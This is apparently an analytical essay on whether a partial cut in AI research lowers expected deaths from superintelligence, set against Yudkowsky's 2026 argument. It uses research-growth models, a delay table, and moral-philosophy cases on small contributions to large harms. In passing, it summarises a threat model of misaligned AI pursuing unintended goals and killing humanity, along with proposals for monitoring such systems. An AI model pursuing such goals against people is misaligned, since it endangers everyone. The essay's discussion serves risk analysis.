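# Whether stopping part of AI research lowers the expected death toll from superintelligence or only delays it

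## The claim that a 5% cut saves no one

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but some executives of AI companies openly plan to, and a number of researchers expect that the first superintelligence would kill every human being. People who take that danger seriously disagree about partial reductions, which are stops or limits that remove some AI research or computing power while the rest continues. For example, a company might close its laboratory, or a country might restrict the chips that AI runs on. A partial reduction might save lives, or it might save nobody and only delay the deaths.

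In April 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argued that stopping part of AI research would only delay the deaths. He made the argument in three sentences about a hypothetical 5% cut, and he assumed a particular view of the danger without defending it there.

### Why some researchers expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and its president, Nate Soares, presented this view to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and reconstructs its argument step by step.

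The claim starts from how engineers make a large AI model. They arrange billions of numbers into a repetitive structure, then run an optimization procedure that adjusts the numbers over months as the model processes trillions of words. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. The finished numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can work out what that will be by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

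A chess program defends its queen and lays traps because such moves win games, and one can describe it as wanting to win without supposing that it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks naturally produces wanting in this sense. The system may not want what its engineers intended, however. Natural selection favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet the humans it produced crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful could end up with aims that looked like helpfulness during training but produce different behaviour in new surroundings. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human survival or interests.

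A superintelligence would not need malice to kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up the fear as an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". People would be in its way or of no use to it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight that would follow to a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army, since a superintelligence could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person and copy itself in minutes. They also expect no second attempt, because engineers usually learn from failures and nobody would survive the first serious one.

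Kraus finds this vivid but unproven. He notes that evolution had no engineer who could halt it, run tests and change something, and that AI systems well short of superintelligence might help research how to make the next ones safe. He doubts that a misaligned system would always win, because companies could tighten their security and set cheap models to watch expensive ones. He also thinks the book assumes the world would reach superintelligence without noticing the danger, when job losses, scams and accidents along the way could well alarm the public into acting. Among other critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument to respond to. The people they are answering have criticized their company, Mechanize.

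This disagreement affects how people judge the 5% claim. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone that sure will expect little from a few extra months. We have more reason to ask what might happen in those months if, as Kraus thinks, the difficulty of alignment and the public's response are open questions.

### The attack, and what was wrong with it

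The 5% claim comes from *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 April 2026. Three days earlier, someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate alight and injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where, prosecutors say, he had threatened to burn the building down. According to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction". He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported from a July hearing that his lawyer attributes the episode to acute psychosis. PauseAI and the Future of Life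 Institute, two organizations critical of the AI industry, condemned the violence, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*.

Attacking people over the technology they build is wrong, regardless of how long it delays superintelligence, if at all. It also damages the one remedy that Yudkowsky thinks could work, a worldwide law. Such a law would need support from voters, legislators and rival governments, and people do not join a cause that frightens them. The movement has little support to lose. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which mainly argues that AI safety needs a far broader coalition, estimates that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

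Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a different order. Most of his essay defends a distinction between lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by following the rules, and unlawful force, which they cannot. His main argument against unlawful force is that it would fail. He says he chose this argument because the moral reply would leave some readers unconvinced, whereas "It would not work" answers all of them. He adds, without citing a study, that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest does not, but warned that the literature is coarse.

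Another reader under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explained why this order bothers people. Listeners grow uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work and no loud, simple statement that "terrorism is wrong!" A speaker who goes straight to consequences seems to have abandoned the morality that everyone else shares, and nobody can predict what he will do next. This is a reason to state the moral objection first. The same reader suggested that ordinary morality should still hold in an extreme emergency, because people then need to trust one another more than ever, but wasn't sure that this argument was sound.

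The arithmetic of delay is also best kept separate from the question of violence. If a few months of lawful delay turned out to be worth a great deal, an objection to violence based only on the futility of delay would weaken, but the moral objection would not change. Every case of restraint that follows is lawful, whether it is a company's own decision, a statute or a treaty.

### The passage and the coal plant

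Yudkowsky leads up to the 5% figure with examples from ordinary activism. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station in their own state, he writes, have kept its carbon dioxide out of the air, and the world is a little less warm a century later. He makes the same point about opponents of abortion, for whom every procedure that a state law prevents counts as a gain. In both cases the return is "roughly linear" in the effort, so a campaign that achieves 5% of its aim does about 5% of the good.

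He says superintelligence is different. If 5% of AI research shut down today, he writes, "humanity does not experience 5% fewer casualties". Instead, "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." He adds that the extra time would be less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people working in parallel, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month.

Each tonne of carbon dioxide from burning coal adds to warming, so emitting fewer tonnes reduces warming. Deaths from superintelligence, as Yudkowsky describes them, depend on a single event that either happens and kills all N people alive or doesn't happen and kills nobody, so no unit of research adds its own share of deaths the way each tonne adds warming.

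A partial reduction in research can be worthwhile even if deaths jump from none to everyone at some threshold, because nobody knows in advance which side of the threshold the world will land on. The sensible measure is expected deaths, which is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome weighted by that outcome's probability. If everyone in a population of N dies with probability p, and otherwise no one dies, expected deaths are p × N. With N at 8.3 billion and p at an illustrative 80%, that is about 6.6 billion. Lowering p to 79% reduces expected deaths by 83 million, even though either everyone dies or no one does.

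The passage's modest claim is that cutting research by 5% does not cut deaths by 5%. In the example, a 5% cut in deaths would require p to drop from 80% to 76%, and there is no reason why deaths should fall by the same percentage as research. The drastic claim is that the cut prevents no deaths at all, which requires p to stay at 80%.

Three questions are tangled together here:

- Does the probability of catastrophe fall?
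- Does the number of deaths fall?
- Do the deaths come later?

Yudkowsky's answers are no, no and yes, and some of them can be right while others are wrong. Deaths can come later without the probability of a catastrophe changing. The gain then appears only in life-years, the total years lived by all people, which increase when a death is postponed even if none is prevented. The number of deaths can also fall while the probability of a catastrophe stays the same, if the catastrophe becomes one that some people survive. And if the probability falls, expected deaths fall with it, even if the only possible outcomes are that no one dies or everyone does.

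### What has to be true for the claim to hold

Four premises, taken together, yield the conclusion that a 5% cut saves no one:

1. The outcome is all or nothing.
2. Others replace whatever a stopped company or researcher gives up.
3. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, so it does not slow down in proportion either.
4. Nothing that happens in the time gained changes the outcome.

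Yudkowsky defends the all-or-nothing premise by comparing harms that reach progressively further. A product that endangers only its willing customers is a matter between them and the seller. Cigarette smoke reaches the person at the next table, so a city or a country can reasonably set its own rule. A superintelligence kills people on the far side of the planet and could be built in Iceland as well as anywhere else, so he wants a ban that is effective everywhere. This comparison shows that distance would protect nobody from a superintelligence that had already won, but not that every misaligned system would win. Kraus suspects that a system only moderately smarter than people might struggle to invent the weapons in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people without killing everyone. If outcomes like that are likely, the two-outcome calculation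 is too simple, and a measure could do good by making the disaster smaller.

The essay's longest argument is that others would replace whoever stopped. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders shut down its AI research altogether, the researchers would leave for other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, already sells everything it can produce. Yudkowsky thinks individual researchers are replaceable too. If the person about to make the next advance were removed, somebody else would make a different one "a few months later".

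Even a few months is a delay, so the replacement is imperfect even in Yudkowsky's own account. These examples also don't match the 5% passage, which supposes that 5% of research really has stopped and nobody has taken it up. The examples are reasons to think that stopping a particular company would not produce a 5% cut in the first place. The coal comparison leaves out replacement too, since blocking a power station in one state saves no carbon dioxide if a utility builds the same station across the border. So even if Yudkowsky is right about Hassabis, that leaves open what a real 5% cut would do.

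The premise about research speed covers that case. Some work has to happen in sequence, because a team can't plan the follow-up to an experiment until the experiment has finished. Extra people also get in one another's way or chase the same idea. Economists describe this with a parallelization exponent, λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. At λ = 1, speed rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and below 1 the returns diminish. If λ is below 1, a 5% cut in researchers slows research by less than 5%. Yudkowsky states the direction of this effect but not its size.

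Replacement and diminishing returns shorten the delay, but they cannot make a useful delay useless. The claim that a 5% cut saves no one therefore needs the fourth premise, that nothing people do with extra time can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky assumes this premise when he writes "100% dead", and it is the only one of the four that he never argues for in the passage. If it is true, a delay of thirty years leaves the probability of catastrophe the same as a delay of one week, and the nine women and the replaced executives are irrelevant. If it is false, even a short delay has some chance of mattering, and the dispute is then about how long the delay would be.

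Whether a delay prevents catastrophe depends on two dates. The arrival date is when someone first builds superintelligence. The readiness date is when people become able to build it safely, or when an enforced worldwide ban begins to prevent anyone from building it. Catastrophe comes if arrival precedes readiness, so a delay prevents it only if it pushes arrival past readiness. The delay needed depends on the original gap between the two dates, which nobody knows.

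One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected, roughly, that if Google's laboratory closed while Google was ahead, the world might gain months to pass global legislation or make a breakthrough in alignment. The commenter added that local efforts accumulate, and that a few like-minded states can press the others towards an agreement. Someone replied that some local efforts help to build a coalition for global action, while others, including political violence, make it harder. This does not refute the commenter's point about lawful efforts.

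Yudkowsky could partly answer this. In 2023 he guessed that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and a few months would hardly shorten a gap of that size. But a ban is a second way to reach the readiness date, and his essay argues for one. He wants governments to gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. As evidence that this is possible, he cites the treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says people achieved by working hard and building a coalition. Building a coalition takes time. He also describes telling advocates of a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a provision against exporting chips to countries without similar rules. Anyone who believes that a law could still arrive in time,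 and that legislators can improve a bill when they hear a good objection, has accepted that extra time could change the outcome. How much difference it could make depends first on how long a delay a 5% cut would cause.

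## How long a delay a 5% cut would cause

Nobody knows when superintelligence will be built, but suppose it is four years away. If 5% of all AI research stopped today and nobody replaced it, superintelligence would be delayed by roughly two to eleven weeks, according to simple economic models of research.

The delay would be short mainly because AI research is expanding so quickly that the remaining 95% would soon be as large as the original 100%. Diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky gave as the explanation, contribute less.

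### Why extra researchers add less and less

Frederick Brooks, who had run IBM's project to write an operating system for its mainframe computers, used the comparison with nine women and one baby in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He pointed out that some steps have to happen in sequence, and that people spend more of their time explaining things to one another as a team grows. Ten people make 45 pairs who might need to talk, and twenty make 190. Newcomers also take up the time of the colleagues who train them, so Brooks thought adding staff to a late software project makes it later.

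Growth economists describe diminishing returns of this kind with an equation. Charles Jones published a model in 1995 of how researchers produce new technology, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form it reads:

speed of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is the amount of research effort and A is the level of technology reached so far, such as how efficiently an AI system uses computing power. The constant δ only sets the units. The parallelization exponent λ works as before, so at λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

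Superintelligence takes longer to reach if ideas are harder to find, but we don't need β to work out how a cut changes the time remaining. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rearranges the equation to show that A^β rises in proportion to the cumulative total of R^λ. Reaching a given level of technology therefore takes a fixed total of R^λ. If R falls, research has to go on for longer to reach that total.

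### If research stays the same size

The easiest case to calculate is one where research effort would have stayed constant. After T years the total is T × R^λ. If we remove a fraction f of the effort throughout, each year contributes only (1−f)^λ times as much as before, and reaching the same total takes T × (1−f)^(−λ) years. The delay is the extra time:

delay = T[(1−f)^(−λ) − 1]

With four years remaining, λ = 0.5 and a 5% cut, the work takes about 2.6% longer, which is 1.2 months. At λ = 1 the same cut adds 5.3%, or two and a half months. (It adds slightly more than 5% because a workforce at 95% of its size needs 1/0.95 times as long.)

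Large cuts cause far longer delays than small ones. Each tenfold reduction in research multiplies the total time by 10^λ, which is about 3.2 at λ = 0.5. At that value, removing 90% of the research would extend a four-year timeline to nearly thirteen years, and removing 99% would extend it to forty.

### If research keeps growing

Suppose that research effort would have grown fivefold every year, and that a cut removes 5% of it without affecting the growth rate. Effort would return to its level before the cut in about 12 days. It would then reach each later level about 12 days later than it would have without the cut.

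To turn this into a formula, write the growth as e^(gt), where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple (1.61 for fivefold growth). The delay is then approximately:

delay ≈ ln(1/(1−f)) / g

The delay doesn't depend on the number of years remaining or on λ. A low λ reduces the initial slowdown, because the speed of research falls only by a factor of (1−f)^λ. But it also slows the recovery, because the speed of research then grows at a rate of λg instead of g. The delay is the loss, λ × ln(1/(1−f)), divided by the rate of recovery, λg, so the λs cancel.

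The approximation slightly overstates the delay, because researchers still get some work done during those first 12 days. With four years remaining and λ = 0.5, the exact delay is about 11 days.

The table compares the two models for larger cuts, again assuming four years remain. It also includes threefold growth, which fits current estimates of research effort better than fivefold growth does.

| Share of research removed | Constant effort, λ = 0.5 | Effort grows threefold a year | Effort grows fivefold a year |
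|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | 17 days | 12 days |
| 50% | 20 months | 7.6 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 8.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 99.9% | 122 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years |

A 5% cut causes little delay in any column. The columns differ more for larger cuts because, when research effort is growing, each further tenfold reduction adds only the time it takes to grow tenfold, which is 1.4 years if effort grows fivefold a year. Even removing 99% of research only returns it to its size a few years earlier, and it then starts growing again. A delay of decades would require stopping the growth as well.

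### How fast research is growing, and what λ is

The growth columns fit recent figures better. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but training a finished model is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that staff and experimental computing both triple each year.

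The growth could slow if electricity or capital runs short, or if the economy is too small to pay for ever larger computers. The constant-effort column would then be more accurate, although the period would probably also be longer than four years.

The evidence on λ is much weaker. Tadepalli explains that data on AI progress do not let us estimate it separately from β and the other exponents. Researchers can instead estimate the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. In the simplest version of Jones's model, this equals λ/β. Central estimates in the studies Tadepalli compares include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, with wide ranges around them. But the return would be 1 whether λ and β were both 1 or both 0.25. In the constant-effort model, a 5% cut would cause a delay of 77 days in the first case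 and 19 days in the second. The 0.5 in the table is a convenient middle value, not an estimate.

Not every economist includes a penalty for parallel work. In Benjamin Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, progress rises in direct proportion to the research budget at any given moment, which amounts to λ = 1. (He is not the Jones of the 1995 model.)

The equation itself may also be wrong for very large changes. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that it predicts infinite progress at once from infinitely many researchers working in parallel, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress extra researchers can add.

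If AI companies are already close to such a limit, the last 5% of researchers add almost nothing, and the delay is even shorter than in the table. After a 99% cut, the few researchers left would rarely duplicate one another's work, so λ might be close to 1 for them, and the delay could be several hundred years rather than the 36 in the constant-effort column. A single value of λ probably doesn't describe both ends of the table.

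### People and chips

Five per cent of AI research might mean 5% of the researchers, 5% of the chips they experiment on, or both. The nine women in the analogy stand for researchers, but *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* treats chips as the scarce resource. Losing 5% of both reduces research effort by 5%. If only one shrinks, the effect depends on how easily the other can replace it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing can replace people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computing per employee. The size of that response gives an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if people and chips can readily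 replace each other and 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of how easily chips can replace people. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means that chips replace people easily. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and it gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chips had become cheaper, but experiments near the frontier had grown so much that each one cost more relative to a salary. Whitfill and Wu treat both results with caution because they had only 27 observations. They also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if this share changed much over the years.

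The contradiction matters less for a 5% cut than for a large one. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research money goes on computing. With that share, losing 5% of researchers while keeping every chip would lower research effort by about 1.7%, whether the elasticity is 2.58 or 1. The loss would approach the full 5% only if people and chips work in nearly fixed proportions. Losing 90% of researchers would lower research effort by 38% at an elasticity of 2.58, by 54% at 1, and by 90% if the proportions are fixed.

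Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the pessimistic result about chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If those experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. However, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to discover and check. Both findings can be true if researchers have so far sustained progress by finding enough improvements that need little computing.

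### When AI does the research

AI researchers have so far been human, but AI systems already write much of the code at AI companies. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Economists and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes it as plausible.

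Nobody has yet shown that a self-sustaining acceleration is happening. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high, but even it implies a gain of only about 9% per point, because Anthropic's models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025. They also think the gain per point is rising. Tadepalli ran simulations across the range of published estimates, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He says this figure is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one.

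The length of the delay again depends heavily on whether a shortage of chips limits AI progress. Economists have estimated how much a shortage of machines limits what additional workers can produce in other industries. Applied to AI, those estimates imply that an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers, with no new chips, could speed up progress by a maximum of between 2 and 100 times. Forethought finds a maximum below 10 implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early.

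A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, added that the ratio of people to chips has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, and the author found this convincing. He had estimated a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite the fixed supply of chips, where an explosion means the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect at least some acceleration, but think scarce computing and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen it.

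The effect on the delay is easier to work out than the odds of an explosion. In the constant-effort model, the numbers of people and chips are fixed, and the cut removes 5% of each. Fewer chips run fewer AI researchers, so total research effort, human and artificial, is 5% smaller at every level of technology. Each step therefore takes (1−f)^(−λ) times as long, as before. But if automation has shortened the remaining four years to six months, the same percentage increase is a much shorter delay. At λ = 0.5, a 5% cut adds about five days instead of 1.2 months, and a 90% cut adds about thirteen months instead of 8.6 years.

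A bigger cut would not prevent the explosion in this model either. Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration depend on how quickly AI improves relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find, not on the number of people or chips. Cutting a fixed stock of people or chips therefore changes how long the acceleration takes, but not whether it eventually occurs.

The growing-effort formula still gives an upper limit on the delay. Suppose people and chips both grow fivefold a year. Twelve days after a 5% cut, the reduced effort has as many people and chips as the full effort had on the day of the cut, and its technology is at least as good. The delay therefore can't exceed 12 days, however strongly AI speeds up its own development. If the two inputs grow at different rates, the slower one sets the limit. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year,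 and at that rate making up a 5% loss takes 22 days.

Removing chips also takes away more research effort when AI systems do the research instead of people, because it reduces the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. The loss of effort then approaches the full 5%. The comparison to nine women who can't make a baby in a month fits less well too, since a company can run AI researchers faster as well as in greater numbers. Experiments would still take time, but the thinking between them might take very little.

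### When a 5% cut adds 5% or more

Five per cent of four years is 73 days, so Yudkowsky's "not 5% more time" is right for every figure in the top row of the table. With constant effort, it is right as long as λ is below about 0.95. Above that, the delay is slightly longer than 73 days, reaching 77 days at λ = 1.

A 5% cut would cause a longer delay if it slowed the growth of research than if it removed a share of research once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The paper extrapolates from a horizon of 39 minutes that doubles every 218 days, and reaches tasks of one month after 4.8 years. If a one-time cut made the starting horizon 5% shorter, that date would move back by 16 days. If slower growth made each doubling take 5% longer,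 it would move back by almost three months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and argue that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. In their model, developers use computing power both to train AI systems and to run the experiments that improve the algorithms, so slower growth in computing power holds back both. As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where only the computing power differed and the algorithms were the same. The time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the model requires, although two families are not much evidence.

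They then used OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its computing slows from about 2028. AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. These forecasts are probably out of date, because they are based on the older trend of the horizon doubling every seven months, and it has doubled about every four months since 2023. They also assume there will be no software intelligence explosion. If one happened, slower growth in chips would cause a much shorter delay.

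Under their rule, the delay in the four-year illustration depends heavily on whether a cut slows growth or happens only once. If computing grew 5% more slowly, superintelligence would arrive about two and a half months late, compared with two or three weeks for a one-off loss of 5%. Halving the growth rate would delay it by four years, but halving the amount of research once, and letting it grow as before, would delay it by only five to eight months.

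The other exception is a cut that hits a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones and Tadepalli both model research as a large set of necessary tasks, where doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. If the lost 5% were the only people able to do one of those tasks, the remaining 95% would soon have to stop and wait. The length of the delay would then depend on how long it took to train someone else, or an AI, to do the missing work, rather than on the size of the cut.

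## When a short delay changes the outcome

A 5% cut in research effort would delay superintelligence by about 12 days if that effort is growing fivefold a year. A delay that short would almost certainly make no difference to whether people survive, but even a small chance of saving 8.2 billion people can be worth a great deal. That chance depends on how likely the world is to finish preparing only days too late, and on whether the people doing the preparing would lose time as well.

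### Near misses

Catastrophe follows if superintelligence arrives before people are ready for it. A 12-day delay therefore changes the outcome only if people would otherwise have been ready less than 12 days too late. If they would have been ready thirty years too late, the delay still leaves them almost thirty years too late, and if they would have been ready in time anyway, they don't need it.

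For a short delay, this gives a simple formula:

fall in the probability of catastrophe ≈ h × d

Here d is the delay in years and h is the chance per year of a near miss. For instance, if h is 2 percentage points a year, there is a 2% chance that readiness would come within the first year after arrival.

Twelve days is about 0.033 years. If each year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, a twelve-day delay lowers it by about 0.066 points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduces expected deaths by about 5.4 million. If a year of delay lowers the probability by only 0.01 points, twelve days reduces expected deaths by about 27,000.

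In the first case, the delay has roughly one chance in 1,500 of saving everyone, and otherwise it saves no one. Yudkowsky's phrase in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, "100% dead after slightly more time", is accurate for nearly every future in which the catastrophe would have happened without the delay.

The two values of h reflect very different beliefs about the gap between the dates. If readiness is equally likely to fall anywhere from ten years before arrival to forty years after it, the probability of catastrophe is 80%, and each of the fifty years accounts for 2 percentage points.

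The lower value suits someone who is confident that readiness is decades away. Yudkowsky has guessed that making superintelligence safe would take thirty years. If superintelligence is four years away, readiness would come about 26 years late. If the uncertainty around that figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a little over seven years, h is about 0.01 points. But that curve leaves only about one chance in 5,000 of avoiding the catastrophe. Yudkowsky was less pessimistic when he told a newspaper columnist that the chance of catastrophe was 99.5%, which leaves one chance in 200. Widening the curve to match his estimate raises h to about 0.14 points, and the 12-day delay then lowers expected deaths by about 390,000.

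There are no data on how often civilizations narrowly fail to prepare for superintelligence, so none of these figures is empirical. The formula works only for short delays, because the chance of a near miss changes as the delay gets longer. On the bell curve, the first year of delay helps very little and the twenty-sixth helps the most, which is one reason a ten-year slowdown needs separate treatment.

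The chance of a treaty could raise h far above the value that pessimism about technical work alone would imply. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will agree on an enforced worldwide ban during a particular decade, with every year equally likely. If superintelligence arrives in the middle of that decade, there is a 1% chance that the ban would have come in the following year. With h at 1 percentage point, a 12-day delay lowers expected deaths by about 2.7 million. Yudkowsky may be right to expect that near misses will be rare without a treaty, but anyone who thinks a treaty is achievable has to allow for one that comes slightly too late.

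### Votes, chickens and paper T-shirts

Moral philosophers have debated small contributions to large harms for decades. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) asks how a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can object to an act that seems to change nothing. In one of his examples, people in a fishing village each take an extra fish. At first this does no damage because the remaining fish replace the lost ones, but eventually someone takes one fish too many and the stock crashes.

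Kagan calls this a triggering case. If n people overfish and one unknown person among them triggers a total loss B, each has a 1/n chance of being responsible. The expected harm of each person's act is B/n, the same as if everyone caused an equal share of the damage. Buying a chicken may work similarly. If a butcher reorders 25 chickens after every 25 sales, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, which averages one extra chicken per purchase.

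Elections have the same structure. Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981) answers two essays that advised ignoring tiny chances. It uses an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit more than 200 million people, the expected benefit of voting is more than twice what the average person would gain, which may well outweigh the trouble of going to the polls.

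Kagan separates triggering cases from a harder kind, in which no single act makes a difference that matters. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which increases the current too little for the victim to notice. If no single switch makes the pain worse, the expected harm of flipping one is zero, and Kagan needs a different argument to condemn it. AI research that ends in sudden extinction resembles overfishing, which is a triggering case, so a small reduction can still have an expected benefit.

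A 5% cut does not necessarily achieve 5% of what a complete stop would. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows why with the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbour burns the rest. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to give each customer about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But Richard's sales history makes an 18,001st sale extremely unlikely, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero, even though enough purchases would change what he prints.

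This is a good objection to assuming that the benefit is proportional to the share of AI research stopped. On that assumption, if stopping all research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 80% to zero, stopping 5% of it would lower the probability by 4 points and expected deaths by 328 million. A 12-day delay would lower expected deaths by only a sixtieth of that, even when h is 2 points. If readiness is certain to come at least twenty years late, the delay would not lower them at all, because the world, like Richard when his sales are well short of the threshold, would be too far behind for 12 days to change the outcome.

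But Budolfson's example depends on years of steady sales figures, and we have no comparable record of how far readiness would lag behind superintelligence. The less we know about that gap, the more widely we should spread our probability over its possible lengths, including gaps of a few days. Anyone who treats h as zero has to justify being sure that readiness isn't close, and a general belief that alignment is hard isn't enough.

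The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Budolfson criticizes along with Kagan, replied that the attacks on such calculations fail, and that even significantly different results could still justify changing one's behaviour. In an earlier paper, he had supposed that the chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people stop eating chicken, which would spare 250,000 birds a year. One person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, but the harm at stake is correspondingly large. The same reasoning applies to a low h. A chance far below average can still be worth taking if it requires a modest sacrifice and 8.2 billion lives are at stake.

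*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that if a buffer like Richard's makes one person's choice useless, it also makes that choice useless for a whole group too small to reach the threshold. If a 12-day delay is worthless because readiness is certain to come 26 years late, then a five-year delay is worthless too. The pessimist's argument therefore counts equally against small cuts and anything else that fails to close the gap.

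### If readiness slips too

So far the calculation has assumed that people keep preparing at their usual pace during the delay. They may not. The same cut could take money or computing power away from safety researchers, or politicians might relax because the danger seems further off. The readiness slip is the share of a delay in the arrival date by which the readiness date also moves back. If the slip is s, the formula becomes:

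fall in the probability of catastrophe ≈ h × d × (1 − s)

| Readiness slip | Time gained from a 12-day delay | Expected deaths if h is 2 points a year | Expected deaths if h is 0.01 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 days | 5.4 million fewer | 27,000 fewer |
| 50% | 6 days | 2.7 million fewer | 13,000 fewer |
| 100% | none | no change | no change |
| 120% | 2.4 days lost | 1.1 million more | 5,400 more |

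At a slip of 50% the benefit halves, and at 100% it vanishes. At 120% the delay does harm, because readiness moves back further than arrival does, and some worlds that would have been ready just in time no longer are. (The last row assumes that narrow successes are as common as near misses.)

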